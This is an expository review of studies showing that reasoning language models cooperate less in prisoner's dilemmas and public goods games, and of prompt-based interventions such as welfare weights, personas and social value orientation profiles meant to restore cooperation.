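# Prompting and training interventions that restore cooperation in reasoning language models

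## How reasoning lowers cooperation, and what restoring it would mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers produce such models by further training, usually reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. This method has brought large gains in mathematics, programming and planning. But in 2025 two groups of researchers found that, in games where each player gains by free-riding, reasoning models often cooperate less than similar models that answer straight away.

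Games of this kind are social dilemmas. Each player does better by not cooperating, yet all of them do worse if nobody cooperates. Overfishing and stalled climate agreements have the same structure. Social dilemmas matter for language models because companies have begun to deploy models as agents that negotiate, buy and settle disputes for people, and the other party may also be a model. Researchers have tried to restore cooperation by changing the instructions in the prompt, editing the record of past rounds and training the model further. Judging those attempts requires knowing how much reasoning lowers cooperation, and in which models.

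### Two games and their payoffs

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides the clearest measurements, using games taken from experiments with people. In its prisoner's dilemma, two players start with 100 points each. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to give all 100 points to the partner or keep them. Points given are doubled, so the partner receives 200. The table shows how many points a player ends up with.

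| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives | 200 | 0 |
| Player keeps | 300 | 100 |

If the partner gives, a player earns 300 points by keeping and 200 by giving. If the partner keeps, the player earns 100 points by keeping and none by giving. Keeping earns 100 points more in both cases, so it is a strictly dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more than the alternative whatever the other players do. The same reasoning applies to the partner. If both players keep, they earn 100 points each, when they could have earned 200 each by giving.

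Mutual keeping is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual giving is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 200 points to 300 by switching to keeping.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of four players starts with 100 points and either contributes all of them to a common pool or keeps them. The pool doubles, and all four players share it equally, including those who contributed nothing. A contribution of 100 becomes 200, of which 50 returns to the contributor. If k of the other three players contribute, a player who keeps ends with 100 + 50k points and a player who contributes ends with 50 + 50k. Contributing always leaves a player 50 points worse off, so keeping is again the dominant choice, even though each player would finish with 200 points if all four contributed and only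 100 if none did.

All this holds for a single round. In a repeated game, a partner can respond to a player's choice in later rounds, so cooperation may benefit even a selfish player. Li and Shirado's prompts left this possibility open by describing "future interaction" as uncertain and never saying that the game would end after one decision. So a model that reasons its way to keeping the points gives the textbook answer for a single round, but it also disregards later rounds that the prompt did not rule out.

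### What happens when a model reasons first

Li and Shirado took their hypothesis from psychology. In a 2012 experiment, people who had to decide quickly gave more than people who took their time, though later attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. To look for the same pattern in a language model, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, play the public goods game 100 times in each condition. They measured the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player gives something up and others benefit.

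GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado then told it to write a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing, and asked again whenever it wrote the wrong number. With five or six steps, the cooperation rate had already dropped by roughly 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Letting the model review and revise its first answer lowered cooperation by a similar amount, 57.7%. One of the five-step chains of thought began by clarifying the objective, went through the consequences of each option and ended with maximising self-interest, an objective the prompt had not set.

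That experiment isolates the effect of writing out steps, but in a model that reasons only on request. To study trained reasoning models, Li and Shirado compared five pairs of models, each pair from one developer, again with 100 trials per game. The figures are the number of trials in which the model cooperated.

| Pair (without reasoning → with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
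|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every case, but by different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so its cooperation could not fall much further. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation fell by four points in one game and six in the other.

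The model pairs also differ in how well they isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 are separate products, so Li and Shirado had to assume that the two share most of their training data and design. Claude and Qwen allow a cleaner comparison because the same model runs with its thinking mode off or on. The effect evidently varies by model. In the prisoner's dilemma, turning on thinking took Qwen3-30B from always cooperating to never cooperating, but barely changed how often Claude cooperated.

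Reasoning models also gave less in a third game, in which the model decides how much of its 100 points to give a partner who has none. GPT-4o gave about 50 points on average, while the reasoning model o1 gave 42. Qwen3-30B's giving fell from 50 points to 10 when it reasoned.

Reasoning made all five model families less generous, but it did not make all of them less willing to enforce a norm. Li and Shirado let each model give up 6 of its own points to take 30 from a player who had stolen from another. GPT-4o punished the player in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking did so in all 100, slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

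### Groups that play for many rounds

A reasoning model that declines to pay for others could still come out ahead, as reasoning models do on most other tasks. Li and Shirado tested this by putting GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, in every mix from all GPT-4o to all o1, and having each group play the public goods game for ten rounds. They ran each mix 100 times. The models saw the full history of the game so far but were not told in advance that there would be further rounds.

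Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. These totals appear to exclude the points players are given each round. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's wealth, so four players who always contribute would gain 4,000 over ten rounds. The two results therefore correspond to cooperation rates of about 98% and 19%. The o1 rate is consistent with the roughly 20% that Li and Shirado observed in all-o1 groups from start to finish, which means o1 did not cooperate more as poor results accumulated.

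In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners, at least in the early rounds, by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. This advantage faded as GPT-4o contributed less over time, and the decline was steeper in groups with more copies of o1. Li and Shirado found that cooperation in evenly split groups started at 95% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1, then settled below 50% overall. o1 contributed modestly more when it played alongside GPT-4o, so it did not defect unconditionally. An o1 agent in a mixed group could earn more than its partners and still earn less than any member of a group made up only of GPT-4o.

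People in this position often turn to rewards and punishments. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the same option. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round every agent receives 20 tokens and contributes any number of them to a pool, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before its members share it equally. An agent that contributes c tokens, in a group of N members whose contributions add up to C, finishes this stage with

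(20 − c) + 1.6 × C / N

tokens. In a full group of seven, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, so contributing nothing is the Nash equilibrium here as well. Agents also hold 20 further tokens for a second stage. Counting those, they end the round with 52 tokens each if everybody contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes.

Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group can spend their second-stage tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gives the recipient one token or takes away three. Sanctions create another dilemma, because the agent that punishes spends its own tokens while everyone else benefits from the better behaviour that follows.

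| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Free-riding decisions (5 tokens or fewer) | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
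| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The models in the top four rows had no reasoning training, and each contributed more than any reasoning model did. Llama-3.3-70B matched the 18.3 tokens that people gave in the experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their design. The reasoning models failed in different ways. Cooperation among o1-mini agents declined until they contributed nothing, o1-preview fluctuated, and o3-mini at its low and medium settings kept contributing about 10 tokens regardless of what happened.

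o3-mini's average contribution rises when it is set to reason more, which doesn't fit the pattern of more reasoning lowering cooperation. But its contributions at high effort were split, with about 66% of decisions at 15 tokens or more and about 30% at 5 tokens or fewer. The agents also earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if they had all contributed nothing. Punishment is probably the reason, since each token spent on it removes three others, and o3-mini at high effort had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards of any model. Because of cost, o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview each played only one run, which is too little to establish a trend.

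Contributions and earnings can also come apart in the other direction. GPT-4o-mini contributed generously and still earned less than o1-preview.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model, reasoning or not, to write down its reasons along with its decision. GPT-4o did so and never free-rode, whereas in Li and Shirado's one-round game, writing a handful of reasoning steps removed most of GPT-4o's cooperation. The games differ in several respects, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that what the reasons contain matters more than whether the model writes any.

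The researchers used GPT-4o to categorise the models' reasons for their contribution decisions. The four cooperative models' reasons included fostering cooperation in 91.5% of decisions, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini, but they also included maximising payoff in 84.5%. One of Llama-3.3-70B's reasons, for example, was that a full contribution might influence how others hand out rewards. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini's reasoning was that contributing nothing was optimal because the group had no way to enforce cooperation.

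Changing the game did little to make o1-mini more cooperative. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, which reduces how much a contributor loses per token, the model's mean contribution fell to 1.4 tokens. Describing the game as a community project cut its free-riding from 69% to 46% of decisions. The researchers ran each variation only once. The agents in the main experiment saw five past rounds, which may also have affected the results, since *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer histories can lower cooperation.

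### Where each model starts

Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and baseline cooperation rates vary widely among newer models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. Ten of these were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompt stated the number of rounds, usually ten. Pooled over the ten cooperation games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

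Cooperation rates can rise or fall sharply from one model version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models do not always show the same pattern as smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5.3 had a cooperation rate of 23.0%, and GPT-5.4 had one of 48.4%.

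The cooperation rates in the headline range come from two groups of models and are not strictly comparable. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and they played each combination once. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played one another and copies of themselves. A model that answers cooperation with cooperation will cooperate more often when its partners do. But the difference in partners cannot explain the whole gap, because in rounds after the partner had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

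Affonso's explanation is the developer's training, particularly the stage that shapes a model's values and manner. This is a reasonable guess, since all four of Anthropic's frontier models fall between 69.0% and 71.5%. But Affonso observed finished models and did not vary their training, and he acknowledges that such data cannot identify the cause. OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5% to 53.7%, so knowing the developer does little to predict an individual model's result.

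Reasoning made little difference in the three pairs where Affonso could compare it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at 39.8% without thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, reached 36.6% in Affonso's games, above DeepSeek-V3's 31.0%. One plausible reason is that these games last several rounds and show the model its partner's record, so it can reason about more than the dominant strategy. The other 22 models can't clearly be treated as a non-reasoning group, because Affonso lists Gemini 3 Pro as a model without thinking, while *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) counts Gemini 3 as a reasoning model.

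In one-shot games, the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models may be closing because non-reasoning models have become less cooperative. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models defect with or without reasoning. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found the same in eight newer models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, with the older GPT-4o as the only exception.

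Overall cooperation rates also don't show why a model cooperates, but its choice in the last round of a game of known length gives a clue. Nobody can retaliate after the final round, so a selfish player defects in it. In a ten-round game, the choice in round nine then cannot affect round ten, so that player defects in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. People mostly ignore it until late in the game, and their cooperation rate in the last round is typically between 10% and 20%.

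Affonso found three patterns of cooperation across rounds. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in every first round and in 56% to 59% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% in round nine to 0.0% in round ten. GPT-5 Nano's rate never exceeded 2.7%.

Affonso interprets the Claude results as cooperation that the model values for its own sake, and the Gemini results as reputation-building that ends when a good reputation is no longer useful. Affonso also acknowledges that the Claude models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction here. Last-round defection also occurs in models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4.1, whose cooperation rate dropped from 47.1% to 1.5%.

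### Three tests of success

Restoring cooperation means raising a reasoning model's cooperation rate towards that of its non-reasoning counterpart without stopping it from reasoning or weakening its other abilities.

The easiest way to make Qwen3-30B cooperate is to switch off its thinking, which raises its cooperative choices from 0 to 100 out of 100 in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma but also removes its reasoning. The first test of an intervention is therefore whether it raises cooperation in a model that still reasons. Experiments on trained reasoning models with their chain of thought intact can test this directly. Experiments on ordinary models that reason on request, as GPT-4o did in Li and Shirado's step-counting study, provide weaker evidence, and those on models that do not reason at all are only suggestive. If a newer model defects even without reasoning, its non-reasoning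 counterpart is not a useful target, and it makes more sense to compare the model with itself before the intervention.

The second test is whether the model keeps its other abilities. Further training can damage skills it was not meant to change, so researchers need to run the same mathematics or programming problems before and after. They should also test strategic skill, because a model that cooperates only because it can no longer work out the payoffs has lost an ability its users need. Across the 25 models in Affonso's comparison, cooperation varied 48-fold, while scores for coordination and strategic depth varied little, with standard deviations of 6% and 11% of the mean. This is somewhat encouraging, since high cooperation evidently does not require poor strategic play, but a comparison between models cannot show how retraining changes a single model.

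Finally, cooperation can be unconditional or reciprocal. An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever the other player does, while a reciprocator cooperates with those who cooperate and stops cooperating with those who don't. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a model that always gives earns nothing against a partner who always keeps, and the partner collects 300 points every round. Li and Shirado warn that free-riders exploit unconditional generosity. An intervention that made o1 cooperate unconditionally would produce a very high cooperation rate but leave the model too easy to exploit to be used in negotiations.

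Reciprocity can be measured by comparing how often a model cooperates after its partner has cooperated with how often it does so after its partner has defected. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. DeepSeek-R1 distinguishes between the two much less, at 50.7% and 22.8%. Llama-3.3-70B cooperates less after cooperation (14.3%) than after defection (22.2%), although the same model contributed 18.7 of 20 tokens when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had it play with copies of itself.

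Neither self-play nor a one-shot game can distinguish unconditional cooperation from reciprocity. In self-play, all players are copies of one model, so a generous model meets only generous partners. In a one-shot game, the model has no past behaviour to respond to. Telling the two apart requires repeated games against partners who behave differently from one another. The last round also needs to be examined separately, because Gemini 3 Pro defected every time in round ten despite respectable scores of 77.5% and 2.8% on the two measures.

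## Instructions to weigh other players' welfare

A model needs a goal to work out which choice is best, but game prompts often don't specify one. Li and Shirado gave their models the options and the payoffs but described "preferable strategies" as uncertain. A model that assumes it should maximise its own points will then conclude that it should keep them. The most direct remedy is to give the model a goal that includes other players' payoffs. Equally careful reasoning may then favour cooperation.

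### How much weight cooperation needs

One way to write such a goal is

own payoff + w × (sum of the other players' payoffs)

The welfare weight w sets how much a point for someone else counts relative to a point for the model itself. With w = 0 the model is selfish, with w = 1 it maximises the group's total, and with a negative w it tries to make others worse off.

If a player's goal is to maximize its own points plus w times the other players' points, the value of w determines whether cooperating serves that goal. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a player who contributes loses 50 points and three others gain 50 each. This changes the value of the goal by −50 + 150w, so contributing raises it when w is above 1/3. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives loses 100 points and the partner gains 200. This changes the value by −100 + 200w, so giving raises it when w is above 1/2.

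A model that applies w = 0.4 gains 10 by contributing to the pool and loses 20 by giving to the partner, so it cooperates in the public goods game and defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who tested it only in the prisoner's dilemma would wrongly conclude that it had ignored the instruction.

The threshold is always the cost to the player divided by the total gain to everyone else, which makes games easy to compare.

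| Choice | Cost to the player | Total gain to others | Lowest w at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing in Li and Shirado's public goods game | 50 | 150 | 0.33 |
| Giving in their prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Contributing one token in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' groups of seven | 0.77 | 1.37 | 0.56 |
| The same, with the multiplier raised to 2.5 | 0.64 | 2.14 | 0.30 |
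| Giving one point to a partner who has none | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A model that gives other players' welfare a weight of w = 0.4 would start contributing when the multiplier rises from 1.6 to 2.5. o1-mini's contributions fell in its one run with the higher multiplier, which suggests that its weight is close to zero.

An instruction's effect also depends on whether it refers to the sum of the other players' payoffs or their average. The two are the same when there is only one partner. In the four-player pool, however, a contribution costs 50 points and raises the others' average by 50, so contributing is worthwhile only if the weight on the average is at least 1. A model that puts a weight of 0.6 on the average gives in the prisoner's dilemma but keeps its points in the public goods game, while a model with w = 0.4 on the sum does the opposite.

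This kind of goal doesn't depend on how the other players behave. In both of Li and Shirado's games, the points lost and gained by giving are the same whatever the others do, so a model above the threshold keeps giving to a partner who never gives back. It also has no reason to punish a thief in a one-shot game, because both would lose points and the thief's payoff counts too. In these games, a welfare instruction can therefore produce unconditional cooperation but not reciprocity.

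Outside the laboratory, a model may not know what others stand to gain. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes agents' behaviour with a similar formula, which adds a penalty for actions that are far apart. The agents did not know one another's payoffs and tended to assume that other agents' payoffs resembled their own. When players' situations differ a lot, that assumption can lead even a model that weighs others' welfare to the wrong choice.

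### Early tests with role descriptions

The first experiments with such instructions predate reasoning models. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) tested three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo released that year. They also describe an earlier study in which the economist John Horton gave GPT-3 models instructions such as "You only care about the total payoff of both players", which amounts to w = 1. Newer versions of GPT-3 followed the instructions, but they made no difference to the choices of older versions.

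Phelps and Russell gave the model character descriptions instead of explicit goals. They wrote three descriptions for each of five groups: altruistic, cooperative, competitive, selfish and a neutral control. One altruistic character was a "selfless philanthropist", and one competitive character was a "ruthless equities trader". None of the descriptions mentioned the payoffs, so the model had to infer how the character would play.

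Each character then played a six-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected, while a lone defector earned $7 and the partner got nothing. The partner followed one of four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, or tit-for-tat starting with either move. In a separate one-shot game, the model decided how much of a sum to give away. Phelps and Russell also randomly varied details such as the labels and order of the options, and whether the model had to explain its choice. This gave them 450 simulated participants.

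| Role | Cooperation rate, prisoner's dilemma | Share of money given away |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The roles had the expected effects, but in the repeated game the altruistic role raised cooperation by only 11 percentage points over the control rate, while the competitive role lowered it by 22. One likely reason for the smaller increase is that the prompt also stated that the object was to earn as much money as possible, which conflicted with the altruistic role. The results may therefore understate the effect of a consistent instruction.

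In the one-shot results, the median gift in both the altruistic and the cooperative group was exactly half, which does not fit a simple welfare weight. If each dollar given away costs the giver a dollar, a model with w below 1 should give nothing and a model with w above 1 should give everything. The models seem to have associated kindness with an equal split, a rule that is not part of the weighted sum.

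Phelps and Russell expected altruistic characters to cooperate with anyone and cooperative characters to reciprocate. The cooperative characters did cooperate more with partners who cooperated. In the November 2023 version of the model, their odds of cooperating were 3.7 times as high with a partner who always cooperated as with one who always defected. But they were more forgiving than expected. In the journal version of the study, Phelps and Russell (2025) explain that they had expected these characters to cooperate with a constant defector only in the first round. The characters treated constant defectors much like tit-for-tat partners who had opened with a defection.

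Altruistic characters responded less to their partner's behavior in the later version of the model. With the June 2023 version, their odds of cooperating were about five times as high with a constant cooperator as with a constant defector. With the November version, the odds were only 1.7 times as high, and the predicted cooperation rate was at least 75% with every type of partner. The November version was easier to exploit because it was better at playing an altruist.

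Some of the apparent reciprocity could come from a fixed welfare weight, w. With these payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator costs $2 and gives the partner $5, so it is worthwhile when w is at least 0.4. Cooperating with a defector costs $3 and gives the partner $4, so w must be at least 0.75. A model with a weight between the two would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, even in a single round and with no preference for rewarding or punishing. Phelps and Russell's data cannot distinguish a fixed weight from true reciprocity.

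### Do newer models act on the weights?

The obvious next experiment is to give a trained reasoning model such as o1 or DeepSeek-R1 an explicit weight on other players' welfare in Li and Shirado's games, but nobody appears to have published it. There is some reason to expect a strong effect, because a model that calculates reliably should do so just as reliably when given a new goal. This is a prediction, and GPT-3.5's results are too old to confirm it.

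*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports the closest recent test. The experiment gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B instructions for 24 sets of priorities, covering the model's own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. The description of the experiment does not establish whether the models reasoned before choosing, so the experiment cannot count as evidence about reasoning models.

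The models played three games: a public goods game, one in which players must contribute enough to avert a possible loss, and one about sharing a resource that can run out. Each game lasted one to five rounds. The partner followed a fixed rule, which the researchers told the model. They used 500 scenarios for each game, with different payoffs and partners.

Abels and colleagues then inferred the priorities that best explained the choices. Their statistical model allowed for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move, and random error, so that a miscalculation would not automatically look like selfishness. They measured altruism as a, the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's money rather than the player's own. In a two-player game, the welfare weight is then w = a / (1 − a), leaving aside the terms for inequality and the environment.

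The estimate of a averaged 0.052 when models were told to care only about their own payoff (a = 0) and 0.929 when they were told to care only about the other player's (a = 1). These correspond to welfare weights of about 0.05 and 13, far below and far above the thresholds in the table. Without any instruction, the estimate was close to zero for all three models in all three games. The models therefore prioritized their own payoff by default, and a plain description of other priorities was enough to change that.

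Finer distinctions were less reliable. Instructions that gave money in general a weight of 1/3 or 1/2, relative to equality and the environment, produced nearly the same average estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. An instruction to care only about the environment produced an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about averting a loss but 0.42 in the shared-resource game. These figures concern other priorities, but they suggest that describing w = 0.4 in words would not reliably produce a weight between Li and Shirado's two thresholds. An instruction that implies a weight well above both, such as counting everyone's points equally, leaves more room for error.

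### Showing a model its "earlier" choices

Instead of describing a priority, researchers can show the model choices that imply it. Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome relative to their own. In the standard test, a person makes six choices, each from nine ways of allocating points between themselves and another person. One set of options, for example, runs from 100 points for oneself and 50 for the other to the reverse. The result is an angle:

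angle = arctan[(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

An angle near 0° means the person cares only about their own points, and 45° means they care equally about their own and the other person's. The test classifies people below −12.04° as competitive, those up to 22.45° as individualistic, those up to 57.15° as prosocial and the rest as altruistic.

If people could choose any point on a circle of allocations, the welfare weight w would equal the tangent of the angle. The real test offers points along straight lines, so the conversion is only approximate. It puts the border between individualistic and prosocial at about w = 0.41. A person with that weight would contribute to Li and Shirado's pool but keep their points in the prisoner's dilemma.

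*Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) used the measure to check whether models could adopt a given set of values. Later researchers put it into the prompts of agents playing longer games. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), agents with low angles pursued their own points, but the effect of high angles was less clear, partly because players could offset harmful moves by investing more in the group's shared resource. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues gave such orientations to candidates for leadership in a simulated community. Elected leadership raised the group's welfare score by 55.4%, but this setup also added elections and policy proposals, so the gain cannot be attributed to the orientations alone.

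In October 2026, Saponara, Abels and colleagues isolated the effect more cleanly in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. They showed each model six allocation choices made by a real person and presented them as the model's own earlier choices. The prompt also included the social value orientation angle calculated from these choices, the angle's label, and an instruction to "act accordingly". A second version of the prompt asked the model to predict what the person would do. The researchers repeated this for 56 profiles and weighted the results by how common each profile was among the human participants.

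The researchers tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. They switched reasoning off in all eight because they needed the probabilities of the first word of each answer. The results therefore show how the prompt affects models that answer directly.

The game was a centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. Whoever stops takes 75% of it and leaves the rest to the other player. If neither player stops in six decisions, they get nothing in one version and split the pot evenly in the other.

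Higher angles, which represent more prosocial profiles, generally made the models less likely to stop. The one exception was the final decision in the version that ends with nothing, where passing would hurt both players. Higher angles made stopping slightly more likely there, which suggests that the models responded to the payoffs rather than simply associating kindness with passing.

With a few exceptions, the models also stopped more often as the game went on, which the welfare weight w may explain. If the other player will stop at the next turn, a player who passes at the first decision loses 10 points and gives the other player 50, so passing is worthwhile when w is at least 0.2. At the fifth decision, the player loses 90 points and gives 130, so w must be at least about 0.7.

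Saponara and colleagues wanted the models to reproduce the spread of behaviour they had seen in people, not to cooperate more. The profiles reduced the average gap between the models' and people's stopping rates by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and by 36% in the version with an even split. Without a profile, GPT-5.1 always passed in the even-split version, so a better match can mean less cooperation. The match was often still poor with profiles. In the version that ends with nothing, a player who tossed a coin at every turn resembled people more closely than six of the eight models did.

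### Obedience or a cooperative disposition?

A sceptic could object that all these experiments measure obedience, because a model that cooperates when told to value others may be following instructions without having any cooperative disposition.

The evidence largely supports this. The same GPT-3.5 models cooperated 67% of the time as altruists and 34% as competitors. When Saponara and colleagues gave their models the allocation test without a profile, the results changed with the order of the options and the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when it had to predict a person's choice instead of making its own. A model's score on the test also did not predict how it played the centipede game. Abels and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their uninstructed models, which valued both players' money about equally in simple allocation tasks but almost ignored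 the partner's money in the games.

The objection also applies to some of the evidence for selfishness. Tewolde and colleagues describe their models as "instructed with selfish goals", so those models may just be following instructions when they defect in one-shot games. Li and Shirado's prompts set no such goal, so their results are better evidence of what a reasoning model does by default.

For many practical purposes, obedience may be all that a deployer needs. A company that runs a group of agents can include the same welfare weight in every prompt, so it does not need to care whether the agents would have cooperated without it. Saponara and colleagues argue similarly that a model used to simulate people must translate preferences into fitting choices but does not need stable preferences of its own. However, the cooperation may disappear if the prompt omits the welfare weight or a later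 message overrides it.

The reply is weaker when different deployers control the agents. Tewolde and colleagues point out that prosocial prompts depend on users or providers being willing to use them. Suppose two companies each send an agent to play Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma. If both instruct their agents to maximise the total, each company earns 200 points. If only one does, it earns nothing and the other earns 300. If neither does, each earns 100. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the decision to include the instruction is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

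## Personas, relationships and social norms in the prompt

Many prompts are less exact than a welfare weight. They give the model a character, a relationship with the other player, or a story in which one choice is the decent one, and the model has to infer what to do. Phelps and Russell used role descriptions of this kind, and their GPT-3.5 models mostly played as the roles suggested, but some later models have done the opposite.

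Models differ in how strongly a game's setting affects them. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lorè and Heydari found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the setting, such as a diplomatic relation or a casual friendship, but showed little ability to reason about the game's payoffs. Llama 2 and GPT-4 reasoned better about the payoffs.

### When a cooperative persona lowers cooperation

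The most extensive evidence on personas comes from *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, which the prompt presented as a criminal interrogation. In each round, both players chose Option A or Option B and received a penalty, which they had to minimize. The table shows the player's own penalty.

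| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 6 | 0 |
| Player chooses B | 10 | 2 |

Option A is the dominant choice, and Option B is the cooperative one. One line of the prompt gave each player a persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and neither player knew the other's persona.

The researchers repeated the game in five languages and at ten payoff scales, multiplying every penalty by a number between 0.01 and 1,000. This changes the units but not the incentives, so a player who cares only about the penalties should play the same way at every scale. Six models played 12,000 games in total. Each model made 40,000 decisions and produced about 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two tokens per decision is too few for a chain of thought, so the results are about models that answer directly.

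The next table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. A negative number means the personas had the opposite of their intended effect.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +57.7 | +68.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
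| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −91.1 | −67.9 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite responded as intended at every scale. Qwen3 had the most extreme reversal, cooperating in 7.2% of cases under the cooperative persona and 79.8% under the selfish one across all scales and languages. Its average over both personas, 43.5%, hides this reversal.

Han and colleagues think the most likely reason is that "cooperative" is ambiguous in the prisoner story. In game theory, a prisoner cooperates with the partner in crime, but in everyday speech, a suspect who cooperates is helping the police. A model that takes the word in its everyday sense will choose the option that hurts its partner. The researchers did not test this explanation and make no claim about the cause.

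Another possible explanation is that Qwen3 mistook the penalties for rewards, which would swap the options in the prisoner's dilemma. B would then earn more whatever the partner does, but two players would get 6 each if both chose A and only 2 each if both chose B. A cooperative character should therefore choose A and a selfish one B, which is what Qwen3 mostly did. The Arabic and Chinese prompts could encourage this mistake because they list penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. However, Qwen3's reversal is too large to come from those two languages alone. Stating the outcomes as rewards while keeping the interrogation would help separate the two explanations.

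Neither explanation accounts for the models in which the persona's effect changed direction. With the same story, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 23 points less under the cooperative persona when the multiplier was 0.1 and 21 points more when it was 0.25. Models may process small decimals differently from whole numbers, but number format is probably not the whole explanation, because writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation rate by only about one point.

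The payoff scale also mattered more in some languages than in others. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 14% to 100% across the ten scales in English, and from 39% to 77% in Chinese. A persona that works with one payoff scale and language may therefore fail with another.

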